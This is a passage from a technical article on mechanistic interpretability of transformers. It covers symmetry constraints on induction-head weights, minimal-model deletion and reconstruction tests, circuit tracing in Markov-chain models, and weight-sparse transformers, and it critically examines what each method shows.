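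In a simplified version of the model, Yüksel and colleagues started all the attention weights at exactly zero. The heads remained identical, and the model learned only the first group. Swapping two identical heads changes nothing, so both receive the same gradient and stay identical. Batch noise cannot break this symmetry because it comes from the architecture, but a small random difference between the heads at the start can. The full solution needs different heads, but a reader could not tell this from the model's weights.

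Starting the heads nearly identical can delay the missing structure. In a simplified regression version of the task, Yüksel and colleagues prove that if every head starts within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of a common starting point, it stays within $\varepsilon e^{ct}$ of the path that identical heads would follow, where $t$ is time and $c$ is some constant. The guarantee lasts until this bound reaches $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so if $\varepsilon$ is one millionth, the heads stay within one thousandth of the shared path until then. Training on small datasets also led to fewer stages, and a model trained on 600 samples gave the third group very little attention. An analyst who saw only this model could easily miss that the third group affects the next token.

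### Which of the permitted weights grow

Symmetry leaves 19 numbers free in the simplified model, but only three become large. Of these, $\alpha_3$ makes each label attend to its item, $\beta_2$ makes the final item attend to the label that holds a copy of it, and $\gamma_3$ outputs that label. Together they form an induction head. The other 16 stay small even though symmetry allows them to grow. Some blocks in a weight heatmap are therefore nearly empty because symmetry rules them out, and others because the task and the course of training leave them small, but the heatmap alone doesn't show which are which.

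Even the three large numbers grow at different times. Muşat and colleagues analysed a version in which only these three can change, all the input vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and the final item always comes from the last pair. They prove that $\gamma_3$ grows first, then $\beta_2$, then $\alpha_3$. For large $N$, the time to reach one half is proportional to $N$ for $\gamma_3$ and to $N^2$ for the other two.

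The order follows from what each layer can learn before the others work. At first the second head attends equally to everything, so it returns an average of all the items and labels, in which the correct label has a weight of only $1/2N$. This is enough for the output layer to start learning. Once the output layer uses the second head's copy, attending to the correct label reduces the error, so $\beta_2$ grows. The second layer can already match items to labels because the first layer copies a faint trace of each item to its label. Finally, strengthening this trace also reduces the error, so $\alpha_3$ grows. A heatmap made early in training would show a filled output block and almost empty key-query matrices, although the finished mechanism needs all three.

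### The invariant manifold

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to transformers with a standard residual stream and any number of attention layers and heads. In the paper's tasks, the model must predict a token from a list of short groups of tokens. The tasks include recalling pairs, matching longer sequences, and following a chain in which each lookup starts from the result of the previous one.

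Some tokens in these tasks have a fixed partner that the model can memorise, so the proof permutes tokens while keeping partners together, instead of rotating their vectors freely. The position vectors consist of sine and cosine waves with a random offset for each group of tokens. Shifting every wave by half a cycle reverses the sign of all the position vectors, so the average gradient on each token-position block must again equal its own negative and is therefore zero.

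For pairs of tokens and two layers with one head each, 28 numbers describe the weights. The difference from the earlier total of 19 comes from the memorised partners, which add one more comparison:

| | 2025 theorem | 2026 theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Token comparisons | same token | same token, partner |
| Position comparisons | same position, item with label | same position, previous position |
| Layer 1 | 3 | 4 |
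| Layer 2 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Output | 1 × 4 = 4 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Total | 19 | 28 |

Layer 2 has four versions of each comparison because the query and the key can each use the original information or the first head's copy. The output layer can read a token from four places. The total of 28 covers only the key-query products and the output matrix, which have about 50,000 weights in the trained model.

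Musat and colleagues call the set of weights with this form an invariant manifold, meaning that training which starts on the manifold stays on it. They prove this for gradients averaged over the whole data distribution. They state that only their experiments, not a proof, support the further claim that the manifold is attracting, meaning that training which starts nearby moves towards it.

Musat and colleagues trained a two-layer model for 250 steps from a single random seed, and its weights became more closely aligned with the manifold. Alignment could increase because the weights off the manifold shrink, or only because the weights on it grow more. The researchers also removed all weights that were off the manifold from two trained five-layer models, and neither lost accuracy. The removed weights were unnecessary for that accuracy, but they may not have been small.

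The proof also assumes that the output-value matrices are fixed and write to perpendicular subspaces. Musat and colleagues only sketch a possible extension to learned matrices. They claim that the result carries over to feed-forward layers too, but the argument has a gap. It requires that flipping the sign of a position vector also flips the sign of what the layer computes from it. GELU, the usual nonlinear function and the example they give, doesn't do this, because it turns 1 into about 0.84 and −1 into about −0.16. The cancellation that kept the token-position blocks at zero therefore no longer follows.

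On the manifold, the mix of training data affects how fast each circuit grows. The two-layer model can answer with a memorised partner, which takes one large number in the output matrix, or with an induction head, which takes three numbers across the layers. The memorised answer develops first. Musat and colleagues prove that, once it is strong and if the vocabulary is large, it multiplies the induction head's average gradient by about

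$$f_r+(1-f_r)f_v .$$

Here $f_r$ is the share of questions about tokens without a fixed partner, and $f_v$ is the share of the remaining questions where the correct answer differs from the usual partner. If both are 10%, the factor is 0.19, so the induction head's gradient is about a fifth of what it would otherwise be. Its weights may then be close to zero for much of training, although of the two circuits, only the induction head can answer that 19% of questions.

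### Three possible induction heads

An induction head needs two attention heads in different layers. A model with three layers and one head per layer can therefore form one using layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues trained several thousand such models on the same task to see how the starting weights affect the result.

The researchers varied only two starting weights. One, $\beta$, makes layer 2 look for tokens that layer 1 has copied, and belongs only to the circuit in layers 1 and 2. The other, $\beta''$, makes layer 3 look for tokens that layer 2 has copied, and belongs only to the circuit in layers 2 and 3. Each started at a random value between 0 and 0.6, and everything else started at zero. After training, they built three reduced models from each network, each keeping only one circuit's weights. The winner was the circuit whose reduced model had the lowest error.

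| Circuit | Starting weights that favoured it | Whether they belong to the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 2 and 3 | large $\beta''$ | yes |
| Layers 1 and 3 | larger $\beta$ | no |
| Layers 1 and 2 | large $\beta$ and large $\beta''$ | $\beta$ does, $\beta''$ does not |

The circuit with the largest starting weights does not always win, so the size of a circuit's own starting weights easily explains only the first row. The circuit in layers 1 and 3 had no starting weights of its own, but a weight from another circuit helped it win in part of the range.

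Musat and colleagues suggest an explanation based on which parts the circuits share. The circuits in layers 1 and 2 and in layers 1 and 3 both need a previous-token head in layer 1, so progress on one helps the other. A large $\beta$ encourages that shared head. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 needs layer 2 to attend to the previous token, which conflicts with layer 2's role in the circuit in layers 1 and 2, and it competes with the circuit in layers 1 and 3 for layer 3. A large $\beta''$ may therefore help the circuit in layers 1 and 2 indirectly, by strengthening the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which holds back the circuit in layers 1 and 3. The boundaries between winners fit this account, since they are sharp wherever the circuit in layers 2 and 3 is on one side and gradual between the two circuits that share layer 1. The plotted training runs also appear consistent with it, but the researchers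 did not test the explanation by changing one interaction at a time.

The experiment is also much simpler than ordinary training. After every step, the researchers set the weights to zero outside seven chosen directions, so no other structure could develop. A fully random start would involve many more weights, and any of them might affect the outcome. Because the winner is only the best of three reduced models, a losing circuit may still be partly formed in the trained network.

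Even in this restricted setting, models with the same architecture trained on the same task end up with different blocks filled. A nearly empty layer-2 matrix in one model doesn't mean layer 2 is unsuited to the task, since in another model it may contain half of the induction head. The trained weights also may not show why training produced one circuit rather than another, because a weight that influenced the outcome may have no role in the final circuit.

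## Deleting cross-block entries to obtain a minimal model

The standard model that Muşat and colleagues trained has thousands of faint entries around the three stripes in its weight heatmaps. A researcher can test whether these entries matter together by deleting them and running the model that remains.

### The procedure

Building a minimal model in this way takes five steps:

1. Choose a basis, such as tokens and positions, and rewrite each weight product in it.
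2. Group the coordinates, for example into own token, own position, copied token and copied position.
3. Name the blocks that the proposed mechanism needs, and keep them.
4. Set everything else to zero, or replace it with an average.
5. Run the reduced model and the original on the same inputs and compare them.

Step 4 removes the cross-block entries, the weights that link groups of coordinates the mechanism keeps separate. It may also remove faint entries inside the blocks. In the model of Muşat and colleagues, the three named blocks contain 3,072 of the 28,672 entries, but the three stripes contain only 95. "Keeping only the induction head" could therefore mean keeping the whole blocks or only the stripes.

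Step 4 is generally impossible to carry out exactly in a model with more tokens than dimensions, such as GPT-2, because setting one token-to-token entry to zero changes others. A researcher can instead overwrite the attention scores while the model runs, but this does not produce a smaller set of weights.

Researchers use four versions of the procedure, and a good match with the original supports a different claim in each.

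| Version | What the researcher does | What a good match supports |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion after training | Removes weights from the finished model and changes nothing else | The structure is present, and is sufficient on the tested inputs |
| Rebuilding from averages | Replaces each block with a regular pattern, such as one number repeated along its diagonal | The same, and irregularities within the blocks do not matter |
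| Retraining inside the constraint | Trains a new model that can use only the kept weights | The structure is sufficient, and training can find it without the other weights |
| Deriving a reduced network | Designs a smaller architecture around the mechanism and trains it | The mechanism is sufficient in the smaller network, whose predictions can be tested on the original |

All four versions run the reduced model without the rest of the original network. A match therefore can't show that the original *uses* the structure, since other parts of it may perform the same function. The last two versions train a new model, so they can't show that the original even contains the structure.

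### Faint entries that add up

Suppose a head has to find one matching key among 201. In the minimal model, the matching key scores 5 and the other 200 score 0, so the match gets

$$\frac{e^{5}}{e^{5}+200}\approx 0.43$$

of the attention. In the original model, each of the other keys also had 40 active coordinates in the deleted blocks, each with a weight of −0.05. Together these lowered the key's score by 2, and the match got

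$$\frac{e^{5}}{e^{5}+200\,e^{-2}}\approx 0.85 .$$

An entry of −0.05 looks blank on a colour scale that runs to 5, because it has 1% of the full intensity. But deleting such entries halves the attention on the match.

A test on short inputs would barely detect the damage. With 10 other keys instead of 200, deletion lowers the attention on the match only from 0.99 to 0.94. Replacing the deleted contribution with its average over all the keys doesn't help, because it adds the same amount to every score. Softmax cancels that amount, so the attention on the match stays at 0.43. For the same reason, deleting the faint entries would have been harmless if they had also lowered the matching key's score by 2.

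Raising the matching score from 5 to 7 in the minimal model restores the original attention of 0.85. A researcher who lets the remaining weights adjust after the deletion could therefore recover that attention without learning that the original model produced it partly by suppressing the other keys.

### Deletion after training

Musat and colleagues kept various subsets of the four large numbers in their two-layer model's weights, set everything else to zero and ran two tests. Three of the numbers are for the induction head, and the fourth is for the memorised link from each common token to its usual partner. In the context test, no token has a usual partner, so the answer can come only from the sequence. In the memory test, every token has a usual partner, but the relevant pair is missing from the sequence.

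| Weights kept | Loss | Accuracy, context test | Accuracy, memory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.41 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Induction head and memorised link | 1.06 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Induction head | 1.03 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Memorised link | 4.34 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Induction head without its output weight | 4.38 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Induction head without its matching weight | 3.99 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Induction head without its previous-token weight | 7.47 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

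The three numbers of the induction head are enough for the context test, where accuracy falls by only two points. But the reduced model's loss is 0.38 lower than the original's, so it gives the right answer a probability about 1.5 times as high on average (geometric mean). By this measure, the deleted weights were making the original model worse. A researcher who checks only that the loss has not risen would miss this difference between the models.

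The memorised link shows that a component can be sufficient for a task even though the intact model makes little use of it. On its own, the link passes the memory test 99% of the time, but the intact model passes only 22% of the time. Adding the induction head's three numbers to the link lowers its accuracy to 14%, so the induction head mostly overrides the link when the sequence lacks the right pair.

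The last three rows show that the induction head needs all of its parts, but the differences in loss have little to do with how important each part is. Without an output weight, the model gives all 80 tokens the same probability, so the loss is ln 80 ≈ 4.38. Without the previous-token weight, the loss is 7.47, far worse than uniform guessing, because the remaining weights still produce confident answers that are usually wrong. All of these figures come from a single trained model.

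### Aiding directions

The same paper contains a real case of small weights that matter. Musat and colleagues trained two five-layer models to follow a chain of two lookups. Given B C … A B … A, the model has to find that B followed A and C followed B, then answer C.

Each model was first reduced to the 1,428 numbers that the theory allows: 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 for the five attention layers and 64 for the output. To find the circuit, an algorithm then tried removing one number at a time, kept a removal that raised the loss little or not at all, and stopped when any further removal would push the loss over a limit. Because each removal affects later ones, a different order could leave a different circuit.

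Seven numbers remained after the deletions in one model and five in the other. In each model, four of them are the ones a textbook two-lookup mechanism requires. Musat and colleagues call these four essential and the rest aiding directions.

| Weights kept | Accuracy, first model | Accuracy, second model |
|---|---|---|
| All trained weights | 0.938 | 0.906 |
| The 1,428 permitted numbers | 0.953 | 0.906 |
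| All survivors | 0.922 | 0.844 |
| Essential survivors only | 0.594 | 0.719 |

The paper's main text says that the aiding directions improve accuracy marginally, while its appendix calls their effect much more than a slight refinement. The measured accuracies support the appendix. Every accuracy in the table is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests a test on 64 sequences. If so, removing the three aiding directions from the first model reduced its correct answers by 21, too many to be noise, and removing the one aiding direction from the second reduced its correct answers by 8.

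A direction's strength does not show whether it is essential or aiding. In the first model, one aiding direction has a strength of 3.81, more than three of the four essential ones. The second model's only aiding direction has a strength of −0.47, against 2.35 to 5.79 for the essential ones, so it would look faint in a heatmap. It lowers the scores that layer 2 gives to copies of the current token, including the current position itself. As in the worked example, this weak negative weight keeps attention away from the wrong keys.

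A researcher who started from the textbook mechanism would have kept only the four essential numbers, and so left out part of what makes the trained model accurate. The resulting model would still have seemed to partly confirm the mechanism, because it is right more than half the time on a task with dozens of possible answers.

### Rebuilding blocks from their averages

Deletion keeps the exact trained values in the remaining blocks. A stricter test replaces those values with a simple pattern. This makes most sense when a theory predicts the pattern in advance. An early example is *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023), which studies transformers that predict the next observation $s_{t+1}$ of a system, where each observation is a list of numbers. In the simplest case, the next observation is a fixed matrix times the current one,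 plus noise, and the model has to estimate the matrix from the sequence.

von Oswald and colleagues proved that one attention head without softmax can improve such an estimate. Each position $t$ holds three groups of coordinates: a first guess $\Phi_0 s_t$ at the next observation, the current observation $s_t$ and the previous one $s_{t-1}$. With the query side on the rows, the weights are

$$W_{QK}=\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&I\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad W_{OV}=\begin{bmatrix}0&\eta I&-\eta\Phi_0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

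The key-query matrix compares the query's current observation with the key's previous one, which is the same comparison that an induction head makes between tokens. The head then adds

$$\eta\sum_{j\le t}\,(s_j-\Phi_0 s_{j-1})\,(s_{j-1}^\top s_t)$$

to the guess. The first factor in each term is the error that $\Phi_0$ made at an earlier step, and the second measures how similar that step was to the current one. The sum equals one step of gradient descent on the squared errors, with step size $\eta$.

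The construction requires each position to hold the previous observation as well as the current one, but ordinary input supplies only the current one. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore predicted that training would produce an early layer that copies the previous observation into each position. In trained models, a linear map recovered the previous observation almost perfectly from the first layer's output. This is evidence that the copy is present, but it doesn't test whether later layers use it.

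To test whether a trained head has these blocks, a researcher can replace each $n\times n$ block with the average of its diagonal times the identity matrix:

$$B\;\longrightarrow\;\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}B_{kk}\Bigr)I .$$

If an observation has ten numbers and $\Phi_0$ is zero, this reduces the head's two matrices from 1,800 entries to 18. The rebuilt head has to be run on new sequences, because averaging can hide structure. For example, a diagonal that alternates between 2 and 0 has the same average as one that is 1 throughout, but it ignores half the coordinates instead of weighting them all equally.

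If the trained and rebuilt heads have similar test losses, a researcher can also interpolate between them by testing models whose weights lie between the two. A loss that stays low throughout suggests that the rebuilt weights are a tidier version of the trained ones and not a separate solution. However, a high loss in between doesn't prove that the heads use different mechanisms. In a head without softmax, flipping the sign of both matrices leaves the output unchanged, but halfway between the original head and the flipped one, all the weights are zero and the head does nothing. The researcher therefore has to match signs and scales before interpolating.

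Reducing all the trained weights in the five-layer models to 1,428 numbers is also a reconstruction of this kind. For a block that compares tokens, projecting onto the permitted patterns keeps only the average of the diagonal and the average of the entries that link partners. Neither model lost accuracy, so the irregularities inside the blocks hardly mattered, although a few of the regular patterns did. The result depends on a favourable design, in which the heads write to fixed, perpendicular subspaces and the researchers know the right basis in advance.

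### Retraining inside the constraint

A weight that the finished model doesn't need may still have been necessary during training. Deleting weights after training can't reveal this, so Muşat and colleagues also retrained their simplified model from scratch, letting only the three numbers that make up the induction head change, instead of all 19 that symmetry permits. The induction head emerged in much the same way, and slightly sooner. They conclude that its emergence does not depend on the other 16 numbers.

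Musat and colleagues did the same with their two-layer model, setting everything except the four numbers for the induction head and the memorised link to zero after every training step. Both ways of answering developed much as they had in the unconstrained model. They present this as a case of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a randomly initialised network contains a small subnetwork that would match the full network's performance if trained alone. This method fixes the subnetwork beforehand, whereas pruning with learned masks searches for it.

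The retraining runs show that training can succeed without the other weights at any stage, which deletion does not show. They are weaker evidence about the original model, because a retrained model can compensate for the missing weights, as in the worked example. Its loss curve would then look much the same as the original's, even though the two models work differently.

The conclusion may also fail in deeper models. When Musat and colleagues trained three-layer models in which three induction heads could form, which one formed depended partly on the starting value of a weight outside its circuit. Retraining with only that circuit's weights would remove this influence and produce the same head every time.

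### Tracing a circuit one connection at a time

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) combines deletion in a full transformer with a much smaller network derived from it. The training sequences come from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain has ten states and its own transition probabilities. The transformer has two layers, each with one attention head and a feed-forward network, and predicts the next state at every position.

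If there are few chains, the transformer memorises their tables and infers which one applies. If there are more than about 94, it learns to count within the sequence instead. At first it predicts each state from how often it has appeared so far. After a long plateau, the loss drops abruptly as the model starts to count which states followed earlier occurrences of the current state. If the current state has occurred 20 times before and state 7 came next 6 times, the ideal prediction for state 7 is (6 + 1)/(20 + 10) ≈ 0.23.

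The mechanism is a statistical induction head. It works like an ordinary induction head, except that the second layer attends to every position that follows an earlier occurrence of the current state and averages the states at those positions.

To trace the circuit, Gibson and colleagues treated the transformer as a graph with 23 connections, counting the inputs to queries and keys separately. They ran 512 sequences and recorded the vector that passed along each connection. Then, one connection at a time, they replaced the vectors with their average over the sequences and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They kept every connection whose normalised effect was above 0.25.

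Because testing connections one at a time can miss redundant routes, Gibson and colleagues also ablated all the rejected connections together, then tried adding or removing single connections. In the model with the statistical induction head, trained on 1,024 chains, they dropped the connection between the two feed-forward networks and restored one from the second attention layer to the output. After that, removing any connection made the circuit's predictions worse, and adding one improved them only slightly.

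The method worked less well for memorising models trained on 64 and 128 chains, where the small circuit matched the full model poorly and recovering the match took many more connections. In the proposed mechanism, the second attention layer averages information about the whole sequence into a vector that identifies the chain. When Gibson and colleagues inserted the vector from a different sequence, the model predicted according to that sequence's chain. These models therefore use the vector as proposed, but the small circuit around it is not enough to reproduce their behaviour.

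### From the traced circuit to eight parameters

The full transformer is too complicated to analyse mathematically, so Gibson and colleagues derived a smaller network for the case of unlimited chains. They made four simplifications:

- Each state has its own coordinate, so there are no learned embeddings.
- Each attention layer appends its output instead of adding it, and there are no value matrices or first feed-forward network.
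- A learned number for each distance between query and key replaces the rotary position embeddings.
- A weighted average of four simple predictions replaces the final feed-forward network.

The four predictions are the current state, the average of the states that the first head attends to, the average of the states that the second head attends to, and the second head's average of what the first head collected. Because the ten states are interchangeable, each block of the key-query matrices reduces to a single number. This leaves one number for the first layer, four for the second, and three for the weighted average, because its four weights must sum to one.

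The total of eight excludes the position numbers, and each layer can have about a thousand of these for sequences of 1,024 states. Gibson and colleagues also left every entry of the key-query matrices free during training to test the symmetry argument. The loss curve therefore comes from a network with many more than eight adjustable numbers, although nearly all of them turned out not to matter.

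Starting from zero, only two attention parameters grew appreciably. One, $\delta$, makes the first layer attend to the previous state. The other, $\beta$, appeared as a uniform diagonal in one block of the second layer and makes that layer match the current state with the copied ones. The second layer's other three blocks stayed at zero, as did the first layer's content matrix and the second layer's position numbers. The loss fell quickly to the level of frequency counting, stayed there for a long time and then dropped sharply, as in the full transformer.

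The similar loss curve is only modest evidence that the two networks work in the same way, because different mechanisms can reach the same final loss on this task. Gibson and colleagues built another reduced network that can't form an induction head. It uses a feed-forward network to turn each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, averages the vectors over the sequence and predicts from the average. When there are many chains and the vector has at least about 100 numbers, enough for a full ten-by-ten table, its loss approaches that of ideal pair counting.

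### Predictions about training

The reduced network is more informative because it predicts how training should respond to specific changes. Near the plateau, for sequences of length $N$, Gibson and colleagues derive

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx\frac{\ln N}{3N}\,I,\qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt}\approx\frac{\ln N}{3N}\,I\beta+\frac{F_1}{3N}.$$

The number $I$ is positive whenever the next state depends on the current one. $F_1$ measures how much more often than chance a state returns after two steps. For these chains it is about 0.08, so a state returns two steps later with an average probability of about 10.8%, compared with 10% by chance.

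Both growth rates are small but positive, so the parameters drift slowly toward the induction head. Once the parameters are large enough for softmax to sharpen the attention, the loss falls steeply. This explains why an abrupt drop can follow a long plateau without a rare event to trigger it.

If $F_1$ is zero, the equations predict that the matching parameter $\beta$ still grows in proportion to time $t$, but that $\delta$ grows in proportion to $t^2$ instead of $t$, because only the term containing $\beta$ contributes to its growth. Gibson and colleagues tested this by redrawing the second-to-last state of every sequence at random, which removes the two-step correlation and keeps the long-range statistics. In the reduced network, both parameters grew as predicted.

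The second prediction is that the plateau's length should be proportional to $N/\ln N$, so going from 256 to 1,024 states should make it about 3.2 times as long, rather than 4 times. The reduced network followed this law, and so did a two-layer transformer. However, that transformer had no first feed-forward network and used the same kind of position numbers as the reduced network, so it was closer to the reduced network than the transformer whose circuit was traced.

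### The missing feed-forward layer

The traced circuit and the reduced network carry information along different routes:

| Step | Reduced network | Traced circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the second layer's query | directly from the current state | mainly from the first feed-forward network |
| Forming the second layer's key | from the first head's copy | mainly from the first feed-forward network |
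| Choosing what to copy | the state at the attended position | mainly the first feed-forward network's output there |

An induction head does not need the feed-forward network, but the trained transformer relies on it at all three steps. Gibson and colleagues suggest that it may clean up or re-encode the pair of states, and they regard the versions with and without it as equivalent in function. This is reasonable if the question is which statistics the model computes, but the reduced network misrepresents which parts compute them. It implies that the transformer would keep working without its first feed-forward network, while the ablations indicate that it would not.

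Attention heatmaps would not reveal the mismatch, because in both networks the first layer attends to the previous state and the second attends to positions that follow a match. Only ablating individual connections shows that the vectors being compared come from somewhere else.

### A path that helps only during training

The two-step correlation affects the reduced network through its second simple prediction, in which the first head's average goes directly to the output. On the plateau, attending slightly more to the previous state makes this prediction slightly better, because that state is a little more likely than chance to come next. This improvement is the main influence on $\delta$ at the start.

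Once the induction head has formed, the weight on this direct prediction falls to zero, and the final solution uses only the second head's average. Deleting the direct path from the trained network would then change nothing, which could lead a researcher to overlook its role in training. The equations imply that, without this path, the growth of $\delta$ would at first depend almost entirely on $\beta$. A minimal model of how the trained network works can therefore omit a component needed to explain how the network learned its solution.

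The reduced network also leaves out competition with other circuits. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 full transformers on 94 chains, changing only the random seed. Some formed an induction head early, while others still had not formed one after 50,000 steps. In another experiment, they made the previous-state attention learn ten times more slowly without changing the model's computation. This roughly doubled the number of chains needed for an induction head to form, apparently because memorisation had more time to develop first. A network with only the induction head has no competing circuit, so it can't reproduce either result.

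### Where the scaling law fails

To see how far the theory extends, Gibson and colleagues restored learned embeddings, learned query, key and value matrices and a nonlinear output network, but still left out the feed-forward network between the attention layers. With plain gradient descent and the reduced network's position numbers, the plateau again grew as $N/\ln N$. When the model learned from every position in the sequence, not just the last, the trend was consistent with the $N/(\ln N)^2$ the theory predicts for that case.

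The growth laws for $\beta$ and $\delta$ are sensitive to the starting weights. With large starting weights, $\beta$ grew so fast that $\delta$ gained a quadratic part even in unaltered data, while neither parameter followed the simple laws when the starting weights were small.

Switching the optimiser to AdamW, a common training method, removed most of the effect of length. AdamW divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so if longer sequences shrink all the gradients by the same factor, the division cancels that factor. In models that learned from every position, the plateau lasted about equally long at all the sequence lengths tested. In models that learned only from the last position, some dependence on length remained, and Gibson and colleagues attribute this to sampling noise in small batches.

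The scaling law failed altogether with rotary position embeddings. These embeddings rotate the coordinates that hold the content, so position and content no longer have the separate parameters they have in the theory. The transformer whose circuit Gibson and colleagues traced used rotary embeddings and was trained with AdamW on every position. The law therefore does not carry over to the model the reduced network was meant to explain.

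## Circuits in models trained to be sparse

Deleting weights from a finished model can break a computation that depended on many small weights. The alternative is to hold most weights at zero during training, as Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They then searched the trained model for the smallest part that could perform a given task.

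In an ordinary dense model, each neuron reads from every channel (coordinate) of the residual stream, so the model can spread one concept over many channels and neurons. It can do this much less when each neuron has only a few non-zero weights. This constraint also gives the channels a meaning they lack in a dense model, because rotating the axes of the residual stream would undo the sparsity.

### Training with most weights at zero

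Gao and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code, mostly with eight layers and 2,048 channels. The training procedure adds three rules to the usual one:

1. After every training step, keep the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, with the same fraction kept in every matrix.
2. Start with all the weights and lower the fraction steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains.
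3. Leave every neuron and attention channel at least four non-zero weights, so that fewer of them go dead.

A weight at zero still receives gradients, so it can return if an update makes it large enough. The same rules apply to the embeddings and biases. The researchers also allow only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be non-zero. The one exception to weight sparsity is a full table that adds a score for each possible next token given the current one, so the sparse weights don't have to store common token pairs.

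### Learning which parts to keep

The researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they looked for a circuit of nodes and edges. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of a query, key or value, or a single channel that a layer reads from or writes to. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. Because the nodes are so small, these circuits are much finer than ones built from whole attention heads.

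Every node $i$ gets a mask $m_i$, which is 1 if the circuit keeps the node and 0 if it does not. A deleted node stays at its average value $\bar x_i$ over the training text:

$$x_i\;\longrightarrow\;m_i x_i+(1-m_i)\,\bar x_i,\qquad\text{minimising}\quad L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_i m_i .$$

The first term of the objective is the error on the task, and the second is $\lambda$ times the number of nodes the mask keeps. The same mask applies to every prompt and position, and the model's weights stay fixed. A mask that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so the researchers train an underlying number for each node and use the gradient of a smooth curve instead.

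They then adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches the target loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Next, they fit a scale and a shift to the circuit's logits, though they say they don't know whether this is justified in general. They also tune the search settings for each model and task, using 256 pruning runs each time. The result is therefore the best circuit from a long search for small circuits with low task loss. The objective doesn't reward a circuit for working the same way as the full model.

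### The string-quote circuit

One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps.

First, an early feed-forward layer reads the token that opens the string and writes to two channels. The first channel is positive for both kinds of quotation mark, so it detects a quote. The second is positive for a double quote and negative for a single quote, so it indicates the type.

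A later attention head then uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The query at the final position is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening quote, which has a large key. The head copies the type to the final position, where a positive value raises the logit of the double quote and a negative value raises that of the single quote. An attention heatmap would show the head attending to the opening quote in both cases, because the type is only in the value channel.

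The two neurons and two attention channels in this account have 41 edges to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9. Gao and colleagues hope someone could find a circuit this isolated without knowing the task. The other circuits they examined are more entangled. For example, the six channels that count nested brackets have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217.

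### Circuits sixteen times smaller

Gao and colleagues pruned a sparse model and a dense model that had about the same loss on ordinary code. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had roughly a sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's, averaged over the tasks.

Part of this difference comes from counting edges. If ten neurons read from ten channels, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model may have only 10. The sparse circuit would then have a tenth as many edges with the same number of nodes. Fewer edges do make a circuit easier to read, but the ratio alone doesn't show that the sparse model solves the task with fewer components.

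The researchers therefore ran two other kinds of test. In the first, they held every node outside the circuit at its average value, and the circuit still performed the task. In the second, they ablated only the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the network running, and the task loss became far worse. The second result shows that some of what these nodes do is necessary for the intact model's performance on the task.

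The bracket task gives better evidence that the full model uses the circuit. In the circuit, a head averages an "open bracket" signal over all preceding tokens, and the size of the average represents nesting depth. If the full model does this, a long list should dilute the average and make a nested list look flat. Gao and colleagues gave the unpruned model longer and longer nested lists, and it began to close them with one bracket instead of two. The errors tracked the activation of the channel that holds the average. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite error. Similarly capable dense models also fail on such inputs, which suggests that they may count in a similar way, though a model could fail on long lists for other reasons. The match between the sparse model's errors and the channel's activation is more specific evidence that it counts this way.

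Gao and colleagues don't claim that their circuits are fully faithful. The circuits don't meet the standard of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in values from other inputs. They held up much less well even when the deleted nodes were replaced with random values from the training text instead of averages. Gao and colleagues defend using averages by arguing that an unnatural internal state should hurt a circuit far more often than it helps. If so, the method would tend to overestimate the size of circuits, and it would be safe to trust a finding that a circuit is small.

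### What sparse weights cost

At a fixed model size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller and the model worse at predicting code. Making the model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, for both training and use, as a dense model of the same ability. Graphics processors get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Calculations with scattered non-zero weights generally can't run on the faster units.

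The researchers therefore doubt that anyone will train a leading model this way. In a summary of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao says the long-term aim is one fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The researchers had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still lists this as an open problem.

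They also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one by training the two together with "bridges", maps that translate the internal state of one model into that of the other at each layer. They then changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type from double to single, translated the change and added it to the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. A similar experiment with a channel that marks lines beginning with words such as `while` had a weaker effect. These interventions on the dense model show that it responds to the translated directions, but they don't show that the rest of its mechanism matches the sparse circuit.

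### The replication

In February 2026, Jacob Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on a smaller scale and then compared the circuits with the models they came from. Drori trained a dense two-layer model and three sparse ones, with 1 in 64, 1 in 200 and 1 in 500 weights non-zero, on simple English stories. There were three tasks:

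- **Pronouns.** Continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", or the same kind of sentence about Mia with "she".
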